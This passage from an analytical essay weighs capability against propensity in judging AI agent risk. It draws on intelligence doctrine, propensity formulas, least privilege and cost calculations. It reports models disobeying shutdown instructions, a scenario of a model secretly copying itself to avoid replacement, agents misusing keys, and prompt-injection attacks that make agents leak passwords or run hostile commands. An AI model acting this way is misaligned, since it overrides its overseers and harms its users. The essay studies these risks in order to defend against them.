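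They recommend counting how often a behaviour occurs and comparing it with a control condition. Suppose a model disobeys a shutdown instruction in 20 percent of trials after receiving two conflicting goals. If it ignores one of two conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend equally often, the shutdown result may only show that the model handles contradictions badly. The incidents of 2026 have since provided examples of deception and intrusion that no researcher had scripted, but these also need to be counted and compared with controls.

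### A mathematical model of propensity

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, measure propensity on a numerical scale, much as psychologists measure traits such as caution. They begin with a standard formula for capability:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a controls how sharply the chance of success depends on the difference between them. The chance follows a logistic curve, which rises from near zero to near one as ability increases and never falls. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50 percent. With a set to 1, it is 88 percent when ability is two points above difficulty and 98 percent when it is four points above.

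With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30, and a 1 percent chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the $30 gamble is best. A very cautious system takes the $10, and a reckless one goes for the $500. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore describe each task by a band between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

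P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

In this formula, θ is the system's propensity, and A is a factor that makes the probability exactly one in the middle of the band. The paper also replaces a with a + exp(1/r) − 1, where r is half the width of the band. This makes the curves steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the chance of success close to 50 percent at both limits.

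On their scale of risk aversion, the band for the gamble runs from −3 to 1, with −3 the reckless end. When the parameter *a* is 1, the formula gives a 100 percent chance of the right choice for a system at −1, about 54 percent at either limit, and 4 percent for a very cautious system at 3. If the upper limit moves to infinity, the falling curve disappears, leaving the formula for capability.

To measure a model's propensity, the researchers gave it about 250 easy multiple-choice questions with different bands and found the value of θ that made its answers most likely. They tested twelve models on four traits, using standing instructions to push each trait up or down. In most cases, the measured propensity had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the instructions. A business that writes its own instructions for a model can therefore change its propensity considerably without retraining it. Exceptions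 included one model whose measured introversion hardly changed.

They then tested whether information about propensity helps predict which questions a model will answer correctly. Half of the 360 questions couldn't be answered from the text supplied, so a tendency to answer without knowing would lead to mistakes. They measured prediction as the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where guessing gives 0.5. The average was between 0.67 and 0.69 with ratings of the capabilities each question required, and rose to between 0.69 and 0.70 when they added ratings for the tendency to answer without knowing.

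On six other benchmarks, adding propensities improved prediction only slightly. The gain was 0.019 when the predictor had never seen questions from the benchmark it was tested on. When it had, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensity to matter more for agents and long tasks, which they haven't yet tested.

The formulas can also be applied to the claim. Suppose that an agent misuses a key only if it has both the ability and a propensity inside the relevant band, and that the two probabilities can be multiplied. An agent with a 98 percent chance on the capability curve and a 4 percent chance on the propensity curve misuses the key in about 4 percent of cases. Making its ability certain hardly changes that figure, but moving its propensity to the middle of the band raises it to 98 percent. Neither curve ever reaches zero, so this model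 is compatible with premise 1, and a 4 percent rate would soon lead to an accident if such situations were common.

### What questionnaires leave out

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, as do many tests of a model's values. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) that such answers are unlikely to represent what an agent does. To draw conclusions about agents from a questionnaire, a researcher has to assume that a model's answers match its behaviour inside a harness, and that its behaviour in some situations carries over to others.

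They illustrate the gap with a model that is about to be replaced. In a questionnaire, the model reads that it will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. An agent in an office would instead find a cheerful email about tomorrow's update among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a list of files. Nobody would point out that the update affects the agent or suggest that the agent could respond. The agent would also have many possible actions instead of two answers, and each action would change what it saw next.

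A model might therefore give an alarming answer to the questionnaire but never think of copying itself during real tasks, or give a reassuring answer but behave badly in a situation nobody had described to it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and treat the question as an open empirical one. OpenAI found that changing only the harness and instructions could cut a model's rate of out-of-bounds attacks more than a hundredfold, which supports that case.

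Questionnaires can still be useful for measuring how a model responds to instructions, or for comparing versions of a chatbot that only answers questions. For an agent that can delete files, a vendor learns more from realistic tasks with real choices, like those OpenAI used for Astra. Those tests cost more to build, and each covers only a few situations.

### Capability, propensity and affordances in official guidance

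The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most powerful models to consider all of these factors. Developers can follow the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code divides sources of risk into a model's capabilities, its propensities, and its affordances and other features of how people use it. Propensities include tendencies to deceive, break the law, or resist changes to the model's goals. The third group includes access to tools, the level of human oversight, how the developer releases the model, and the number of users.

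An agent's opportunity depends in large part on its access to tools, and the number of users largely determines exposure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international group of experts wrote for governments, likewise treats the danger of losing control of AI systems as depending on both what they can do and how they tend to behave. It also warns that models have become better at telling tests from real use, which makes pre-release test results less reliable.

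Under the Code, a developer that shows a model has a dangerous capability must also estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. For a coding agent, that would mean combining its score on hacking challenges with the rate at which it exceeds its limits in realistic tasks, the keys and tools customers will give it, and the number of sessions they will run. The Code doesn't give a formula for combining these, and for the rarest and worst outcomes, most developers can measure only the hacking score with much confidence.

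## Assuming the worst as a rule for decisions

A developer may know how skilled a model is at hacking without knowing how often the model will misuse that skill. The developer can then plan as if the model will use every dangerous capability it has. This turns the last step of the argument, that people should judge risk from capability alone, into a rule for action that may be sensible even if the prediction behind it is false. Someone who doesn't predict a burglary can still have good reason to lock the front door every night, since locking it takes little effort, a burglary is expensive, and nobody can find out what every passer-by intends.

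### The military doctrine of enemy capabilities

The CIA, set up in 1947, took much of its method for writing estimates from military intelligence. Its most conspicuous borrowing was the idea of an enemy capability, which Abbot Smith explains in *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, an early essay that the CIA released in 1994. An enemy capability is a course of action that the enemy is physically able to take and that would affect the commander's mission. Smith thought that listing what a country can do was closer to science than predicting what it will do, because people could teach and refine the method.

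Some military teachers went further and held that a commander must treat every enemy capability as if the enemy were sure to use it, and must prepare for all of them. This rule closely resembles the last step of the argument about AI. Smith called the military rule "somewhat academic" and doubted that any competent commander had ever followed it strictly.

The doctrine dates from after the First World War. Harold Kehm recalls in *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, a reply to Smith and another writer, that officers had previously tried to work out the enemy's mission and deduce his next move from it. Reformers thought this required clairvoyance and came too close to relying entirely on one guess. Just before the Second World War, an instructor at the American army's staff school supported this argument with the example of a German commander who had changed his mind four times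 in one day and issued three different orders.

Kehm also describes a successful officer who misused the doctrine by teaching his subordinates to choose the plan with the best chance against the enemy's most dangerous capability. Kehm objected that this was the old guesswork again, because it assumed that the enemy would do one particular thing. Under the doctrine, commanders were supposed to compare each plan with everything the enemy could do and weigh its advantages and disadvantages.

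Suppose that an enemy can attack from the north or the south. Under plan A, 100 people would die if the attack came from the north and 900 if it came from the south. Under plan B, 500 would die either way. A commander who prepares for the worst chooses plan B. But if the chance of a southern attack is only 10 percent, plan A would lead to 180 deaths on average, compared with 500 under plan B. Plan B is better only if that chance is above 50 percent, so the commander needs at least a rough idea of what the enemy is likely to do.

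The CIA's estimates left out capabilities that its analysts thought a country was very unlikely to use. Smith's example is that Britain could have conquered Iceland, which would have affected American interests but served no known British objective. The analysts also thought a deliberate Soviet attack on the United States was improbable, but they included the Soviet Union's ability to wage war on it because the consequences would be so serious. They were weighing likelihood against importance. Smith advised them to reject many capabilities as improbable but not to call any of them impossible. He also warned them not to be too confident about likelihood, since few people had expected Tito, the Yugoslav leader, to turn against Stalin.

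### Capability multiplied by intent

In 1958, the political scientist J. David Singer expressed the relationship as a formula:

Threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Charles Vandepeer (2011), in *Rethinking Threat*, shows that intelligence agencies thought of threat as capability times intent long before Singer published the formula. He calls the formula "quasi-mathematical" and doesn't claim that analysts literally multiplied numbers. Multiplication fits better than addition because, as the scholar Richard Betts put it, the threat is zero if either factor is zero. If analysts added the factors, a powerful ally would always count as a considerable threat.

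A developer that argues its model is unable to help make a weapon is claiming that the first factor is close to zero, while one that argues its model reliably refuses to help is claiming this about the second. Judging by capability alone means setting the second factor to one for every country or system, so Britain's threat to Iceland would be judged entirely by its ability to conquer it.

Vandepeer argues that the formula is too simple for threats from terrorist groups, and notes that other writers often add opportunity and vulnerability to it. He examines three attacks, including the London bombings of 2005, which four men carried out with home-made bombs. Many people could probably make such a bomb if they tried, so that ability does little to distinguish the dangerous ones. The formula is also incomplete for AI agents, because it leaves out whether an agent has a key that can delete the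 database and how many sessions it will run.

### Why governments look at capability first

Intentions are hidden, and an adversary can lie about them. Herbert Lin, in *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace* (2012), adds that an adversary's intentions can change faster than its capabilities. A government can reverse its policy in a day, but it may need years to build a fleet. Judgements about capabilities are therefore usually more certain than judgements about intentions, especially for weapons that take a long time to build.

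Even so, governments do not keep the two judgements apart. In 2013, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo published a study of how Britain judged Nazi Germany's intentions before the Second World War, and how the United States judged the Soviet Union's under Presidents Carter and Reagan. She drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. Her evidence best fitted a theory in which political leaders rely heavily on vivid impressions, such as those from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies infer intentions from the adversary's military inventory, which they know most about.

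Counting weapons therefore still involved guessing about intent. An AI company could make similar mistakes if its managers trusted a model because it was pleasant to talk to, or if its testers took a high hacking score as a sign of hostility. Yarhi-Milo did not examine whether the governments' judgements were correct, so her study can't show which kind of evidence is more reliable.

### What worst-case estimates cost

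Lin argues that analysts are most likely to exaggerate a threat when they have little information. Policymakers tend to find very uncertain assessments useless, so analysts have an incentive to understate their uncertainty. Many also feel obliged to describe the worst that could happen. Lin quotes President Lyndon Johnson, who said in 1967 that satellite photographs had shown how many missiles the enemy had. Johnson said that earlier guesses had been "way off" and that the United States had been building things it didn't need.

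An analyst can exaggerate a threat without inventing any facts. Lin describes an assessment that assumes the adversary has every weapon it could possibly have and that each works perfectly, while the defender performs only averagely. Under these assumptions, an evenly matched adversary will always appear stronger. Real attacks have faults. The Slammer worm of 2003 infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, but a defective random number generator slowed it considerably.

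Exaggerating a threat can also provoke the other side. *The Danger of False Peril* (Andrew Stigler, 2016) describes the security dilemma, in which one country arms to defend itself, a second sees this as preparation for an attack and arms as well, and the first takes that as proof of hostility, though both may want only to be safe. Responding to a threat can create new dangers too. Stigler argues that the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to remove a threat, was the main cause of the rise of several terrorist groups, including Islamic State.

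Stigler's most striking example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union at "between one in three and even". The Soviet Union had about 3,300 nuclear warheads then and about 45,000 in 1986. Since the United States lived with the larger arsenal, Stigler concludes that it could probably have tolerated the missiles in Cuba. This is weak evidence, because war may not happen even when the risk is high, and Stigler says he is deliberately arguing against the usual bias towards confrontation. But if Kennedy's estimate was roughly right, the American response was also very dangerous, and a rule based only on the enemy's capabilities does not account for that danger.

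Lin considers cyber threats serious and writes that adversaries' intentions may be as bad as the worst-case assessments suggest. He believes a policymaker who considers the worst outcome likely should put more of the budget into recovering from an attack and working without the damaged systems.

### How far the military reasons apply to AI

Military analysts could count tanks but could not observe intentions. AI developers can't be sure they have found all of a model's skills, because a failed test may only mean that the testers didn't bring the skill out. But they can put the model in the same situation 10,000 times and record what it does, which intelligence agencies could not do with a leader like Stalin. If an agent misuses a key in 300 of those runs, its true rate of misuse in that situation is very probably between 2.7 and 3.3 percent.

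That precision helps little if the agent behaves differently in real use. A developer can check for such a difference when the behaviour is common, but not when it is a disaster that has never happened. Relying on capability therefore makes most sense for rare and severe behaviour in models that are good at recognising tests.

The point about changing intentions applies only partly to AI systems. A model's weights stay the same until the developer changes them, so given the same context next month, the model will assign practically the same probabilities to each output. But the context and the harness can change from one minute to the next, and the agent's behaviour can change with them.

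Capability can change just as fast. A navy needs years to build a fleet, but an AI agent can gain a new ability as soon as it gets a new tool. Lin makes a similar point about cyber weapons, which programmers can improve much faster than a factory can redesign a tank.

An agent's opportunity is usually easier to check than its capability or propensity. The company that runs the agent decides which keys and tools to give it, and can look up what each key allows. The company may miss some, as with the forgotten key at PocketOS, but it can search its own computers far more easily than it can predict a model's behaviour.

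An arms race is hardly a danger between a company and its agent. An agent that loses a permission may try another route to its goal, but it does not build up an arsenal because it feels threatened. The security dilemma could, however, apply in full between governments developing AI. If each assumes that the others will use every capability they acquire, each has a reason to acquire the same capabilities first.

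### Planning for an agent that misbehaves

Security specialists already apply a version of the worst-case rule to agents. Eric Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a working draft, describes the current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and trying to limit the damage. When analysing the threats to a system, he recommends treating the model as "maximally malicious". The damage it can do then depends mainly on the tools and access that people give it. (Rescorla calls these "capabilities", although they correspond to opportunity.)

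Rescorla describes several ways an agent might act against its user's interests, though he doesn't predict that every model will. The agent may make a mistake or follow a badly phrased instruction, the company that supplies the model may be dishonest, or an outsider may use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. A language model receives the user's instructions and the outside text as a single stream, and nobody knows how to make it reliably tell them apart.

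Prompt injection is the best reason to assume the worst. Suppose an email assistant leaks a password once in a billion ordinary messages, but an attacker finds wording that makes it leak the password half the time. The rate for ordinary messages is then irrelevant to the attacker's. It is therefore realistic to assume nearly worst-case behaviour from an agent that reads mail from strangers.

Telling the agent never to reveal a password makes a leak less likely, but the instruction is only more text in the model's input. An engineering control works outside the model. For example, a server that checks the key sent with each request will block any deletion the key doesn't allow, whatever led the model to request it.

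The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, calls such controls deterministic. It contrasts them with probabilistic controls, such as classifiers that flag suspicious text and will miss some of it. The brief recommends that developers use both and not rely on detection alone. It describes limits on tools and actions as valuable when they lie outside the agent's reasoning, where no text in the context can override them.

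This kind of control is also easier to test. A vendor has to run thousands of sessions and count the failures to measure how well an instruction works. An engineer can check whether a server blocks deletion requests by sending one, because the server will treat identical requests the same way. The engineer still has to check every route, since a rule that blocks deletions through the website may not cover the command line.

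Controls can fail too, as OpenAI's isolation of its agents did, but a control that sometimes fails can still greatly reduce the risk. If an agent attempts a forbidden deletion once in a million tasks, and the control independently fails to stop one attempt in 1,000, a deletion happens once in a billion tasks. The control would fail more often against an agent skilled at finding flaws, so this figure is too optimistic for such an agent.

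### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege is to give a person or program only the access its task requires. For an agent that writes a weekly sales report, an engineer would list the tables it has to read, create a key that can only read those tables, and set the key to expire when the job is finished. The engineer would then try to change a record with that key and confirm that the attempt fails. The engineer can do all of this without estimating how likely the agent is to misbehave.

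Some kinds of access are more dangerous together than separately. The Frontier Model Forum describes a rule of thumb called the "lethal trifecta": an agent is much more likely to leak private data if it has access to the data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. A stranger could email such an agent instructions to collect confidential messages and send them back. A company can prevent this by letting the agent read mail only from trusted senders, limiting which messages it can open, or allowing it to write only to approved addresses. The rule only covers leaks, so an agent restricted in one of these ways may still be able to delete every message in the inbox.

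A design called CaMeL, which the brief also describes, allows more flexibility. It turns the user's request into a program in a restricted language, and a special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. If an address came from a stranger's email, the interpreter can detect this and refuse to send anything confidential to it. Rescorla points out that defences of this type can't stop an attacker from influencing the content of an answer, for example by hiding a request for a favourable review in a document the agent has to assess.

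Restricting access makes an agent less useful. The Forum's brief discusses granting permissions only when a task needs them and withdrawing them straight afterwards, but notes that this is awkward for recurring jobs such as updating a calendar every day. Rescorla regards any use of agents as a compromise, because the access that makes an agent useful also makes it dangerous.

Least privilege can't remove the access that a task requires. An agent that can write software can also write faulty software, and an agent that can answer customers can also insult them. If a company took "maximally malicious" literally, it could never run code that an agent had written. For these remaining risks, the company has to check the work or know something about the agent's propensity to cause harm.

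### A recommendation not to use agents at all

The AI Now Institute, which researches the social consequences of AI, goes further and advises organisations not to use agents at all in sensitive settings such as cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure. More generally, it advises against any agent that reads untrusted data and can either run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. Its researchers demonstrated an attack in which coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI ran hostile commands after a user asked them to check untrusted code for security problems.

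The institute's main reason is that models can't reliably distinguish safe instructions from untrusted data. It considers this a design limitation that developers can't fix within the model. It doubts that limiting an agent's autonomy would fully solve the problem. It also rejects human approval as a sufficient safeguard, because people under time pressure tend to trust the machine or stop reading the requests.

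The argument is strongest where attackers are certain to try and a successful attack could disable a power station. It is weaker as a case for a general ban on agents in cyber defence, because other security tools don't meet the standard of "fully" either. The decision also depends on what defenders would do without agents. Rescorla reports that, according to Mozilla, Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Attackers with similar models might have found some of them first. An organisation could avoid much of the danger that AI Now describes by using an agent to look for vulnerabilities in an isolated copy of its own code, with no keys and no connection to live systems.

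### What a permission is worth

Suppose a company's agent performs 1,000 tasks a day, or 365,000 a year, and has permission to delete a database whose loss would cost $2 million. If the chance of an unwanted deletion is one in a million per task, the company can expect an average of 0.365 deletions a year, costing $730,000 a year. If the chance is one in a billion, the average cost is $730 a year.

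Removing the permission also costs money, for example because employees have to do extra work. On average, removal saves money if the chance of a deletion per task is higher than the yearly cost of removal divided by $730 billion (365,000 tasks a year multiplied by $2 million per deletion).

| Yearly cost of removing the permission | Removal pays if the chance per task is above |
|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 7.3 billion |
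| $10,000 | 1 in 73 million |
| $100,000 | 1 in 7.3 million |
| $1 million | 1 in 730,000 |

The agent that writes sales reports never needs to delete anything, so removing the permission costs perhaps $100 of an engineer's time. Keeping it would make sense only if the company believed that the chance of a deletion in any one session was below 1 in 7.3 billion. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take about 22 billion test sessions without a deletion, or 60,000 years of the agent's normal work. The company should remove the permission without trying to estimate the chance.

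It can also be clear that a company should keep an agent. Suppose an agent's whole job is to delete old data, and replacing it with employees would cost $1 million a year. If the agent has passed 3 million realistic tests without a mistake, the upper bound on its failure rate is about one in a million, which puts the average loss at no more than about $730,000 a year. The company should keep the agent, even though the true rate might be anywhere between zero and that bound. If the company assumed that a mistaken deletion was certain and replaced the agent, it would waste at least $270,000 a year.

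Between these cases, the company does need to know something about the probability. Suppose removing the permission costs $100,000 a year, and the chance of a deletion is either one in a million or one in a billion. Someone who assumes the worst would remove the permission. But if the company has good reason to think the higher figure has only a 10 percent chance of being right, the average loss is about $74,000 a year, so removal costs more than it saves. Removal is the better choice if that chance is above about 14 percent, so the company needs only a fairly rough judgement of propensity to decide.

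A tested backup may be a better option for the company than removing the permission or accepting the risk. If the backup would reduce the loss from $2 million to $20,000, the average yearly loss at one in a million would fall from $730,000 to $7,300. Paying $10,000 a year to remove the permission as well would then cost more than it saved. Lin recommends this kind of investment in recovery, which limits the damage from accidents, attackers and careless employees.

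### The harm of guarding against everything

The security writer Bruce Schneier has long criticised worst-case thinking because people who reason this way consider the harm a feared event would do but not what they would give up to prevent it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses "probability neglect" for people's tendency to react to how bad an outcome would be with little regard for how likely it is.

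A company that ranks risks by their worst outcome can easily spend its money on the wrong one. Suppose the agent in the example has a one in a billion chance of deleting the database on each task, and makes a $500 mistake in one invoice out of 1,000. If every task is an invoice, the mistakes cost an average of $182,500 a year and the deletions $730. The mistakes therefore cost the company 250 times as much per year, even though a single deletion costs 4,000 times as much as a single mistake.

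Too many precautions can also weaken each other. If an agent asks an employee to approve 200 actions a day, and one in 10,000 is dangerous, the employee will see a dangerous request about once every 50 working days. By then they will have approved thousands of harmless ones and may have stopped reading the requests. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such approvals can create an illusion of oversight. An employee who finds an agent too restricted to be useful may also give it a personal key, which removes the restriction and hides the risk from the company.

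Defenders of worst-case planning can reply that averages are a poor guide when a loss is irreversible or very large. If losing the database would put the company out of business, a one-in-a-million chance of losing it on each task gives the company an 84 percent chance of closing within five years. The company can't spread that risk over 1,000 businesses as an insurer could. The loss would also be the value of the whole business. If that is $50 million, a precaution becomes worth buying at a probability 25 times lower than before.

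The possibility of an irreversible loss is also a reason to wait for more information. A company that withholds a permission for six months can still grant it later, but it can't recover a deleted database that has no backup. A developer that keeps a model's weights private now can publish them next year, but it can't take them back once they are published. If waiting does little harm and better tests are on the way, more caution can be justified than the average loss alone would justify.

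These are good reasons to accept a lower probability threshold, but they don't make probability irrelevant. Even if the loss of all human life is infinitely bad, a small chance of it can't justify every precaution, because every option carries some chance of the same loss. Using AI to find flaws in critical software could conceivably contribute to a catastrophe, but so could refusing to use it. Sunstein has made a similar criticism of strong versions of the precautionary principle, which forbid taking a risk until someone proves it safe. Because there are risks on every side, the principle taken literally would forbid every choice, including doing nothing.

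Treating the loss as finite but enormous gives more useful results. If a system has a one in 10 million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people, the expected toll is 800 deaths a year, which would justify very expensive precautions even before counting future generations. If the chance is 1 in 10³⁰, the expected toll is less than one death in 100 million trillion years, which justifies practically no precautions. When nobody can show which figure is closer to the truth, a very large possible loss is a strong reason to plan for the higher one, but not to treat the two as the same risk.
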